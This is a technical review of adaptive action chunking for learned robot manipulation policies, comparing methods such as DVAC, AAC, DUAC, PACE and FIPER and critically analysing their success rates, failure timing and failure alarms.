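Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found conditions under which replanning after every action works best. They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks, including attaching a table leg and meshing gears. The policies predicted 15 actions from the two most recent observations.

With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate execution horizon. With automated demonstrators whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, success was highest when the robot executed one action at a time and generally fell as the horizon grew. When the researchers added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the table-leg demonstrator, success again peaked at an intermediate horizon.

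Giving the policy a longer history had a similar effect to removing the hidden behaviour. A real two-armed robot attempted two tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. It made 20 attempts at each task in each setting.

| Success (%) by number of actions executed | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, two observations | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Pill, eight observations | 90 | 80 | 60 |
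| Paper slip, two observations | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Paper slip, eight observations | 85 | 70 | 55 |

Across both tasks, the policy with eight observations succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts when it executed two actions at a time and in 23 of 40 when it executed eight. The policy with two observations did better with longer execution, succeeding 22 times when it executed two actions and 31 times when it executed eight. Replanning sooner helped when the robot had enough recent observations to continue what it was doing.

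These findings are compatible with Goyal's because a robot can stop tipping the bottle as soon as one pill falls out, without returning to the path it would have followed after a perfect action. The two sets of policies may also differ in how well they correct errors. Goyal's robomimic policies learned from people, and most current policies see only one or two recent observations, a combination that did badly at short horizons in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Applying Goyal's method to Zeng and colleagues' long-history policies would show whether those policies make the two runs converge again or succeed even though the runs stay apart.

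### Teaching a policy to recover

Goyal recommends training policies on disturbed states together with the actions that recover from them. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this by adding random noise to the robot's motion while the demonstrator controls it. The software records the demonstrator's intended action, without the noise, so the policy learns the correction rather than the disturbance. They leave some demonstrations free of noise, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones can learn a path that differs from the demonstrator's normal one.

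The noise tends to push the robot furthest in the directions where small errors grow most, which is where the policy most needs examples of recovery. In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner on which chunking did badly, strong enough noise improved performance about as much as methods that repeatedly collect corrections from the demonstrator.

*ARSTAG* (2026), a system that generates training data in simulation, creates larger disturbances. It displaces the arm, or makes a grasp fail and moves the target. An automated expert, given the exact positions of all objects, then plans a way to finish the task. The system keeps only the successful recoveries and leaves the disturbance out of the training data.

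Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, train a policy to recover from errors without collecting new data. Their method, PARS, changes the robot's recorded joint and gripper readings and trains the policy to rejoin the demonstration later in the chunk. Suppose a joint starts at 30 degrees in a demonstration and reaches 40 degrees after ten steps. PARS might change the starting reading to 27 degrees. The policy can choose the first ten actions freely, but the remaining ten must match the demonstration's joint positions, so it has ten steps to make up the 3-degree difference and reach 40 degrees. Ordinary noise training requires the policy to follow the demonstration from the first action.

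On 51 simulated tasks, PARS raised average success by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points for six types of policy. For example, a flow-matching policy went from 58.0% to 66.9%. Ordinary noise training changed success by between −3.1 and +3.2 points. Park and Lee report the best PARS setting for each task, so the gains are somewhat larger than they would be with settings chosen in advance.

Another test started plans from states where a policy had gone off course. Without PARS, these plans generally moved even further from the demonstrated positions. With PARS, four of the six policies planned a path back towards those positions, while the other two still planned to move away, but less. Shorter chunks need a similar ability, because every new plan has to start from wherever the robot is. But the robot always executed all 20 actions before replanning, so the tests don't show whether PARS makes short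 horizons work better. The tests also used exact positions instead of images. With cameras, changing only the joint readings would make them disagree with the arm's position in the image.

Recovery training doesn't fix every problem with short horizons. Zeng and colleagues recorded failed table-leg attempts and marked the point in each where a demonstrator should step in. They then reset the simulation to that point and added a demonstration of finishing the task, in three rounds of 40. The policies got better at basic skills such as inserting and screwing in the leg. But when the original demonstrations contained hidden plans and pauses, the best execution horizon didn't noticeably change, and the robot still idled or kept realigning the leg. The corrections came from the same kind of demonstrator, so a policy with a short history still couldn't tell when to move on. Repeated slow starts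 could persist after recovery training for the same reason.

### Switching to a different plan

A new plan may also fail because it follows the same bad strategy as the old one. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must put an item in a drawer with something already in the way. When people controlled the robot with a can in the way, they succeeded in 91 to 100% of attempts if they removed the can first, but in at most 5% if they left it there. A robot that has chosen to leave the can will gain little from making the same plan again with a new image.

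VINE's planner arranges several possible sequences of subgoals, such as "push the box aside, put the item in the drawer, close the drawer", as branches of a tree. It estimates each branch's chance of success, having learned from both successful and failed demonstrations. A controller based on π0 then carries out the best branch.

In another experiment, the researchers monitored the variance within each action chunk. When it became high, the software lowered the current branch's score and switched to the next best branch. In one attempt, the robot began pushing a box aside, but the variance became high and it put the box on the table instead. In simulated drawer packing with unfamiliar objects, switching raised success from 67.5% to 74.0%. The π0 baseline succeeded in 57.5% of attempts.

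The gain from switching is modest. Most of the success rates for this task are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts per method. If so, the gain amounts to two or three attempts and could easily be chance. The researchers also set the variance threshold by hand for the task. They didn't compare switching with replanning for the same subgoal at the same moment, so any benefit could come from the fresh observation, the different strategy or both.

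VINE builds its tree before the robot starts moving, so the alternative branch may no longer suit the scene. For example, the robot may be unable to pick up the box after pushing it into a corner. The controller also learned only from successful demonstrations, and the researchers say it has limited ability to correct itself after a disturbance. Even a better strategy can therefore fail if the robot has to start it from an unfamiliar position.

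## Do these adjustments prevent failures or only postpone them?

Suppose a robot carrying a full cup has a 1% chance of spilling it in each second, and the task takes 30 seconds. It succeeds in 0.99³⁰ of attempts, or 74%. The software then makes the robot more careful, which halves the risk per second but doubles the length of the task. It now succeeds in 0.995⁶⁰ of attempts, which is also 74%. The careful robot spills the cup less often in the first 30 seconds, in 14% of attempts instead of 26%, but just as often over the whole task.

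An adjustment prevents failures only if it lowers the total risk over the whole attempt. If *λ*(*t*) is the risk per second at time *t* and the task takes *T* seconds, the success rate is

*S* = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *λ*(*t*) d*t*)

A method can raise *S* by lowering the risk per second or by finishing sooner, but a loss from one can cancel a gain from the other.

### What a test would have to measure

The time limit can affect which robot does better. With a 45-second limit, the careful robot would never finish. With a 60-second limit, the faster robot would have time for a second try, and if it could start again after a failure, it would succeed 93% of the time. A fair test gives both methods the same number of seconds, including computing time, and checks whether a longer limit would change the ranking.

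The adaptive method and the baseline should start from the same situations, so that researchers can count repaired failures and new ones separately. A rise from 90 to 92 successes in 100 attempts could mean two repaired failures, or ten repaired failures and eight new ones. The baseline should use the best constant execution horizon, not just the default.

Researchers would also need to record when each failed attempt went wrong. In simulation, a failed attempt usually runs until the step limit, so its length doesn't show whether the robot dropped the cup after two seconds or twenty. The published tests of AAC, DVAC, DUAC and PACE each meet some of these conditions, but none includes the time to failure.

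The real-robot tests of DVAC allow a rough estimate of the risk of failure per unit time, because Feng and colleagues report average task times as well as success rates. If this risk is constant during an attempt, it equals −(ln *S*)/*T*, where *S* is the success rate and *T* is the average task time.

| | 15 actions: time (s) | Risk per second | DVAC: time (s) | Risk per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
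| Put a cube in a bowl | 39.6 | 0.56% | 34.3 | 0.42% |
| Stack three cubes | 67.5 | 0.53% | 56.0 | 0.47% |
| Move test tubes | 80.3 | 1.04% | 64.3 | 0.98% |

Time and estimated risk both fell on all three tasks, which suggests that the adjustments did more than postpone failures. With the test tubes, the time fell by 20% and the risk per second by only 6%, so most of the apparent gain came from finishing sooner. These figures are rough because each success rate rests on 30 attempts and the danger is probably concentrated in the moments when the gripper closes or lets go.

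### Failures repaired and failures introduced

In simulation, Feng and colleagues compared DVAC rollout by rollout with a constant horizon of five actions, using 100 rollouts from each of the four LIBERO groups.

| Rollouts in which the robot succeeded | Only with DVAC | Only with the constant | With neither | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2 | 1 | 0 | 97 |
| Object | 3 | 2 | 0 | 95 |
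| Goal | 8 | 2 | 0 | 90 |
| Long | 8 | 3 | 0 | 89 |
| All four groups | 21 | 8 | 0 | 371 |

DVAC fixed 21 of the baseline's failures and introduced eight new ones. If fixes and new failures were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so DVAC was probably more reliable than this baseline.

The table doesn't show that DVAC detected attempts that were heading for failure and rescued them, even though no starting situation led to failure under both methods. If some situations were especially hard for the policy, both methods would tend to fail in them, so we would expect some shared failures. If failures instead occur at random, the expected number of shared failures is only about 0.5, so zero is unsurprising. But then a second run of the same baseline with fresh noise would also have "repaired" about 20 of its 21 failures, while introducing about 20 others.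 DVAC's advantage is that it introduced only eight.

DVAC's lead also depends on the baseline. Against a constant horizon of seven actions, it was only one percentage point, with a standard error of 1.1 points. There is no count of how many failures DVAC repaired and how many it introduced in that comparison.

Feng and colleagues describe one of the eight new failures in detail. Shortly before a grasp, the variance stayed too low to cross DVAC's threshold, so the robot executed a long chunk of actions when it needed a new image. It missed the object and then ran out of time. With a longer limit, it might have tried again and succeeded, so this attempt counts as a failure partly because of the test's time limit. In other failed attempts, the variance rose only after the gripper had drifted out of position, or stayed low throughout a poor plan.

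On the 16 RoboTwin tasks, DVAC raised the success rate on nine and lowered it on five. Its largest gain was in ranking blocks by size, from 12% to 37%, and its largest loss was in placing an empty cup, from 77% to 68%. The constant-horizon baseline executed all 50 actions before replanning, so some of these gains may come simply from replanning more often.

### How big a difference is too big for chance?

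On RoboCasa, Liang and colleagues measured a success rate of 62.0% for AAC and 61.2% for the best constant horizon, with 2,400 rollouts each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.620 × 0.380/2400 + 0.612 × 0.388/2400) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. AAC's lead of 0.8 points is little more than half of that, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +3.6 points. The formula slightly overstates the error, because every method faced the same 24 tasks, some easy and some hard. Allowing for that gives about 1.2 points, still more than the lead. Even AAC's 2.3-point lead over the default horizon of 16 is less than two standard errors.

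A test would need roughly 50,000 rollouts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 points, which is feasible in simulation but not on a real arm. In Liang and colleagues' real-robot test, AAC succeeded in 49 of 60 attempts and the default in 40, a lead of 1.9 standard errors. Each attempt ended after 600 executed actions. This limit doesn't count time the arm spends waiting for a prediction, which favours methods that predict more often.

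Nie and colleagues give an example of how a small sample can mislead. On a task of picking up two bottles, PACE succeeded in 43.7% of the first 300 rollouts and a constant horizon of 25 in 46.0%. After 900 rollouts each, PACE led by 48.2% to 45.3%. Neither difference is much larger than its standard error.

Over all 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 45,000 rollouts per method, PACE, which doesn't measure uncertainty, beat the same constant by 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 8.9). Chance can't explain that gain, but PACE did better on 40 tasks and worse on the other ten, by up to 4.9 points.

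### A comparison with the columns mixed up

On LIBERO, Feng and colleagues report 98.0% for DVAC and 95.0% for AAC, but the two methods may not have been tested on the same policy. DVAC used π0.5, while the AAC results are identical to those Liang and colleagues obtained with GR00T N1.5. The two papers also list the task groups in different orders but give the AAC results in the same order, so some results appear under different task groups.

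| Success (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC with GR00T, as it appears beside DVAC | 94.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| AAC with GR00T, under the right headings | 94.4 | 98.6 | 94.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| AAC with π0.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| DVAC with π0.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

The mix-up makes AAC look weak on Object, where it did best, and strong on Goal. It doesn't affect the average, but changing the policy to π0.5 does, shrinking DVAC's lead from three points to 0.1.

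That doesn't prove the two methods are equally good, because they were tested on different copies of π0.5. Without any adjustment, those copies scored 94.8% and 97.0%. DVAC started from the lower score and improved it by more. Ranking the methods would require running both on the same copy.

### When the scene is less familiar

Almost every attempt on ordinary LIBERO succeeds, so there are few failures to prevent. Ben-Ami and colleagues also tested π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, with objects placed at increasing distances from their usual positions.

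| Success (%) by size of shift | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon of ten | 89.8 | 54.7 | 34.0 | 10.2 |
| AutoHorizon | 89.4 | 54.4 | 34.9 | 10.4 |
| AAC | 90.1 | 57.8 | 36.3 | 10.6 |
| DUAC | 90.3 | 57.8 | 37.1 | 11.7 |
| Share of the constant's failures that DUAC removed | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

With the constant horizon, the success rate fell by almost 80 percentage points from the smallest shift to the largest. At the largest shift, DUAC's success rate was 1.5 points higher than the constant horizon's, but the standard error of that difference would be 1.4 points even with 1,000 rollouts per setting.

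DUAC also made about 25% more predictions per attempt than the constant horizon (27.8 against 22.2), although attempts were about the same length, averaging 229 steps with DUAC and 230 with the constant horizon. A constant horizon of eight actions would have led to about as many predictions as DUAC made, but the researchers didn't test one on LIBERO-PRO.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with a weaker policy. At a shift of 0.2, AAC raised GR00T's success rate from 11.3% to 17.9%. At 0.3, the rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, and at 0.4 the robot never succeeded with or without AAC. Adjusting the horizon helps most when the policy still has some chance of reaching the object.

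The type of change may matter as well as its size. On LIBERO-Plus, DUAC improved success most when the cameras were moved, from 60.7% to 63.9%. When the robot arm's starting position was changed, success fell from 83.2% to 81.7%. A policy should steer back from an unusual starting position, but more frequent images evidently didn't help it do so.

Ben-Ami and colleagues found that the average uncertainty measured by DUAC rose with every increase in the shift, as success fell from 99.6% with objects in their usual places to 10.2%. The measure therefore tracked the growing difficulty, but replanning earlier could hardly reduce it.

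### A pencil case that stays half open

Some failures remain even when the robot replans at sensible moments. In one of Nie and colleagues' real-world tasks, a two-armed robot had to open a pencil case with its left gripper and then put a pen in with its right. In one failed attempt, the case was only partly open when the right arm brought the pen towards it. PACE replanned after seven actions and again after six, so the policy received several new images of the partly open case, but it kept trying to insert the pen. A different execution horizon would not have sent the left arm back to finish opening the case.

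PACE still increased successes on this task, from 3 in 30 attempts with full chunks to 10 in 30. The robot earns partial credit for completing individual steps, and these scores give some evidence that PACE did more than postpone failures. If it had only let attempts get further before failing, the failed attempts would have earned more credit. Assuming that every success earned full marks, failed attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100 with full chunks and 28 with PACE. So PACE seems to have turned some failures into successes, while the remaining failures got no further. The experiment didn't test a shorter constant horizon, which might have prevented just as many failures.

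An adjustment can prevent a failure only if something triggers it in time and the policy can produce a better action from the robot's current state. Both conditions can hold when a cup has moved slightly and the policy can reach its new position, when a grasp is a few millimetres off, or when a policy whose plans are usually good happens to sample a bad one.

The half-open pencil case meets only the first condition, as do most attempts at the largest LIBERO-PRO shift. DVAC's missed grasp meets only the second, because the variance stayed low. Goyal's simulations suggest that the second condition is often hard to meet, because replanning seldom reduced an existing error. A robot can also spill or break something before any signal rises, and then a better plan comes too late.

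### When should uncertainty stop the robot?

If the policy has no better action, the same uncertainty signal could be more useful as a warning of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIPER, which predicts failure from action entropy and a test for unfamiliar observations.

FIPER samples 30 to 256 chunks and divides the space around the gripper into cells. For each future step, it finds the share *p* of samples in each cell, calculates the entropy as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, and sums this over the chunk. If the samples split evenly between two cells, the entropy for that step is one bit, whether the cells are 5 or 50 cm apart. If 32 samples land in 32 different cells, it is five bits. FIPER's entropy can therefore distinguish two clear plans from widely scattered samples better than AAC's, which grows with the distance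 between the plans.

The test for unfamiliar observations uses two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to match the first's output on observations from successful rollouts. It matches well on similar observations and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between the two outputs suggests that the robot is seeing something new.

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent predictions and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from 50 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 per task on real robots. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table.

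| | Failures flagged (%) | Successes flagged (%) | Average time of alarm (% of maximum length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 92 | 44 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar observations alone | 89 | 55 | 18 |
| Both (FIPER) | 92 | 35 | 30 |

Requiring both signals removed some false alarms without missing more failures, but the alarm came slightly later. Alarms based on a single prediction, rather than a window of predictions, flagged most successful attempts. This suggests that the robot should respond to a brief rise in uncertainty by shortening a chunk, and to a lasting rise in an unfamiliar scene by stopping.

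Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how often the policy fails. If FIPER's rates applied to a policy that fails in 5% of attempts, then in 1,000 attempts FIPER would flag 46 of the 50 failures and about 330 of the 950 successes, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. For a policy that fails half the time, nearly three in four alarms would be correct.

Whether the robot should stop also depends on how bad a failure would be. If stopping always prevents the failure, the robot should stop when the probability of failure exceeds the harm of an interruption divided by the harm of a failure. If a broken glass is as bad as 20 interruptions, that threshold is 5%. Neither FIPER nor DVAC's variance provides this probability. Feng and colleagues say that the variance is not a calibrated estimate of uncertainty or safety, and suggest combining it with visual feedback, contact and task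 progress to detect failures.

### Could silent adjustment delay or hide an alarm?

Römer and colleagues ran each policy with a constant execution horizon of four or eight actions, so their results don't show how a varying horizon affects the alarm. There are several reasons to expect it to interfere with the alarm, but none of them is based on measurements.

The alarm's window counts predictions instead of seconds. Suppose an alarm needs ten high readings. A robot that executes four actions per prediction triggers it after 40 actions. If an adaptive method chooses 16 actions per prediction, the alarm comes after 160 actions, or never if the trouble lasts only 80. AAC could delay or miss alarms in this way, because its entropy rule doesn't shorten chunks when uncertainty is uniformly high. A method that shortens them would trigger alarms sooner and probably cause more false ones. Measuring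 the window in seconds and averaging the readings would reduce this problem.

Changing speed could also make the failure alarm less reliable. FIPER's best-performing thresholds vary over the course of an attempt, because entropy normally does. If the robot runs at half speed, the alarm will compare its approach with the grasps of earlier rollouts. Some measurements support this concern. Thresholds that varied with time gave more false alarms than a constant one, which Römer and colleagues attribute to attempts where the robot did subtasks in a different order or at unusual times. Setting the thresholds from rollouts with the adjustments switched on should help.

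Methods that pull new plans towards the previous one, such as self-guided diffusion and real-time chunking, could hide uncertainty more directly, because they make samples more alike even if the policy is just as uncertain. An alarm based on those samples would partly measure the guidance, so it would need separate, unguided samples. Shortening a chunk, as AAC does, doesn't hide uncertainty as long as the alarm measures entropy over the whole predicted chunk. If the alarm measured only the actions the robot executed, AAC would remove the uncertain part before the alarm could detect it.

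An alarm can also miss the same failures as the adjustment. FIPER raises an alarm only when entropy is high, so even in an unfamiliar scene it could miss a stuck policy whose samples barely differ, like those in Chen and colleagues' study of idling. A separate check on progress would be more likely to catch it, for example by stopping the robot if the gripper and the objects have not moved after several replans.

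Fewer alarms after switching on an adjustment would therefore be hard to interpret. The robot might have avoided trouble by looking sooner, or the adjustment might have lowered the readings while the robot kept failing. Counting the failures that occurred without an alarm would distinguish between these explanations.
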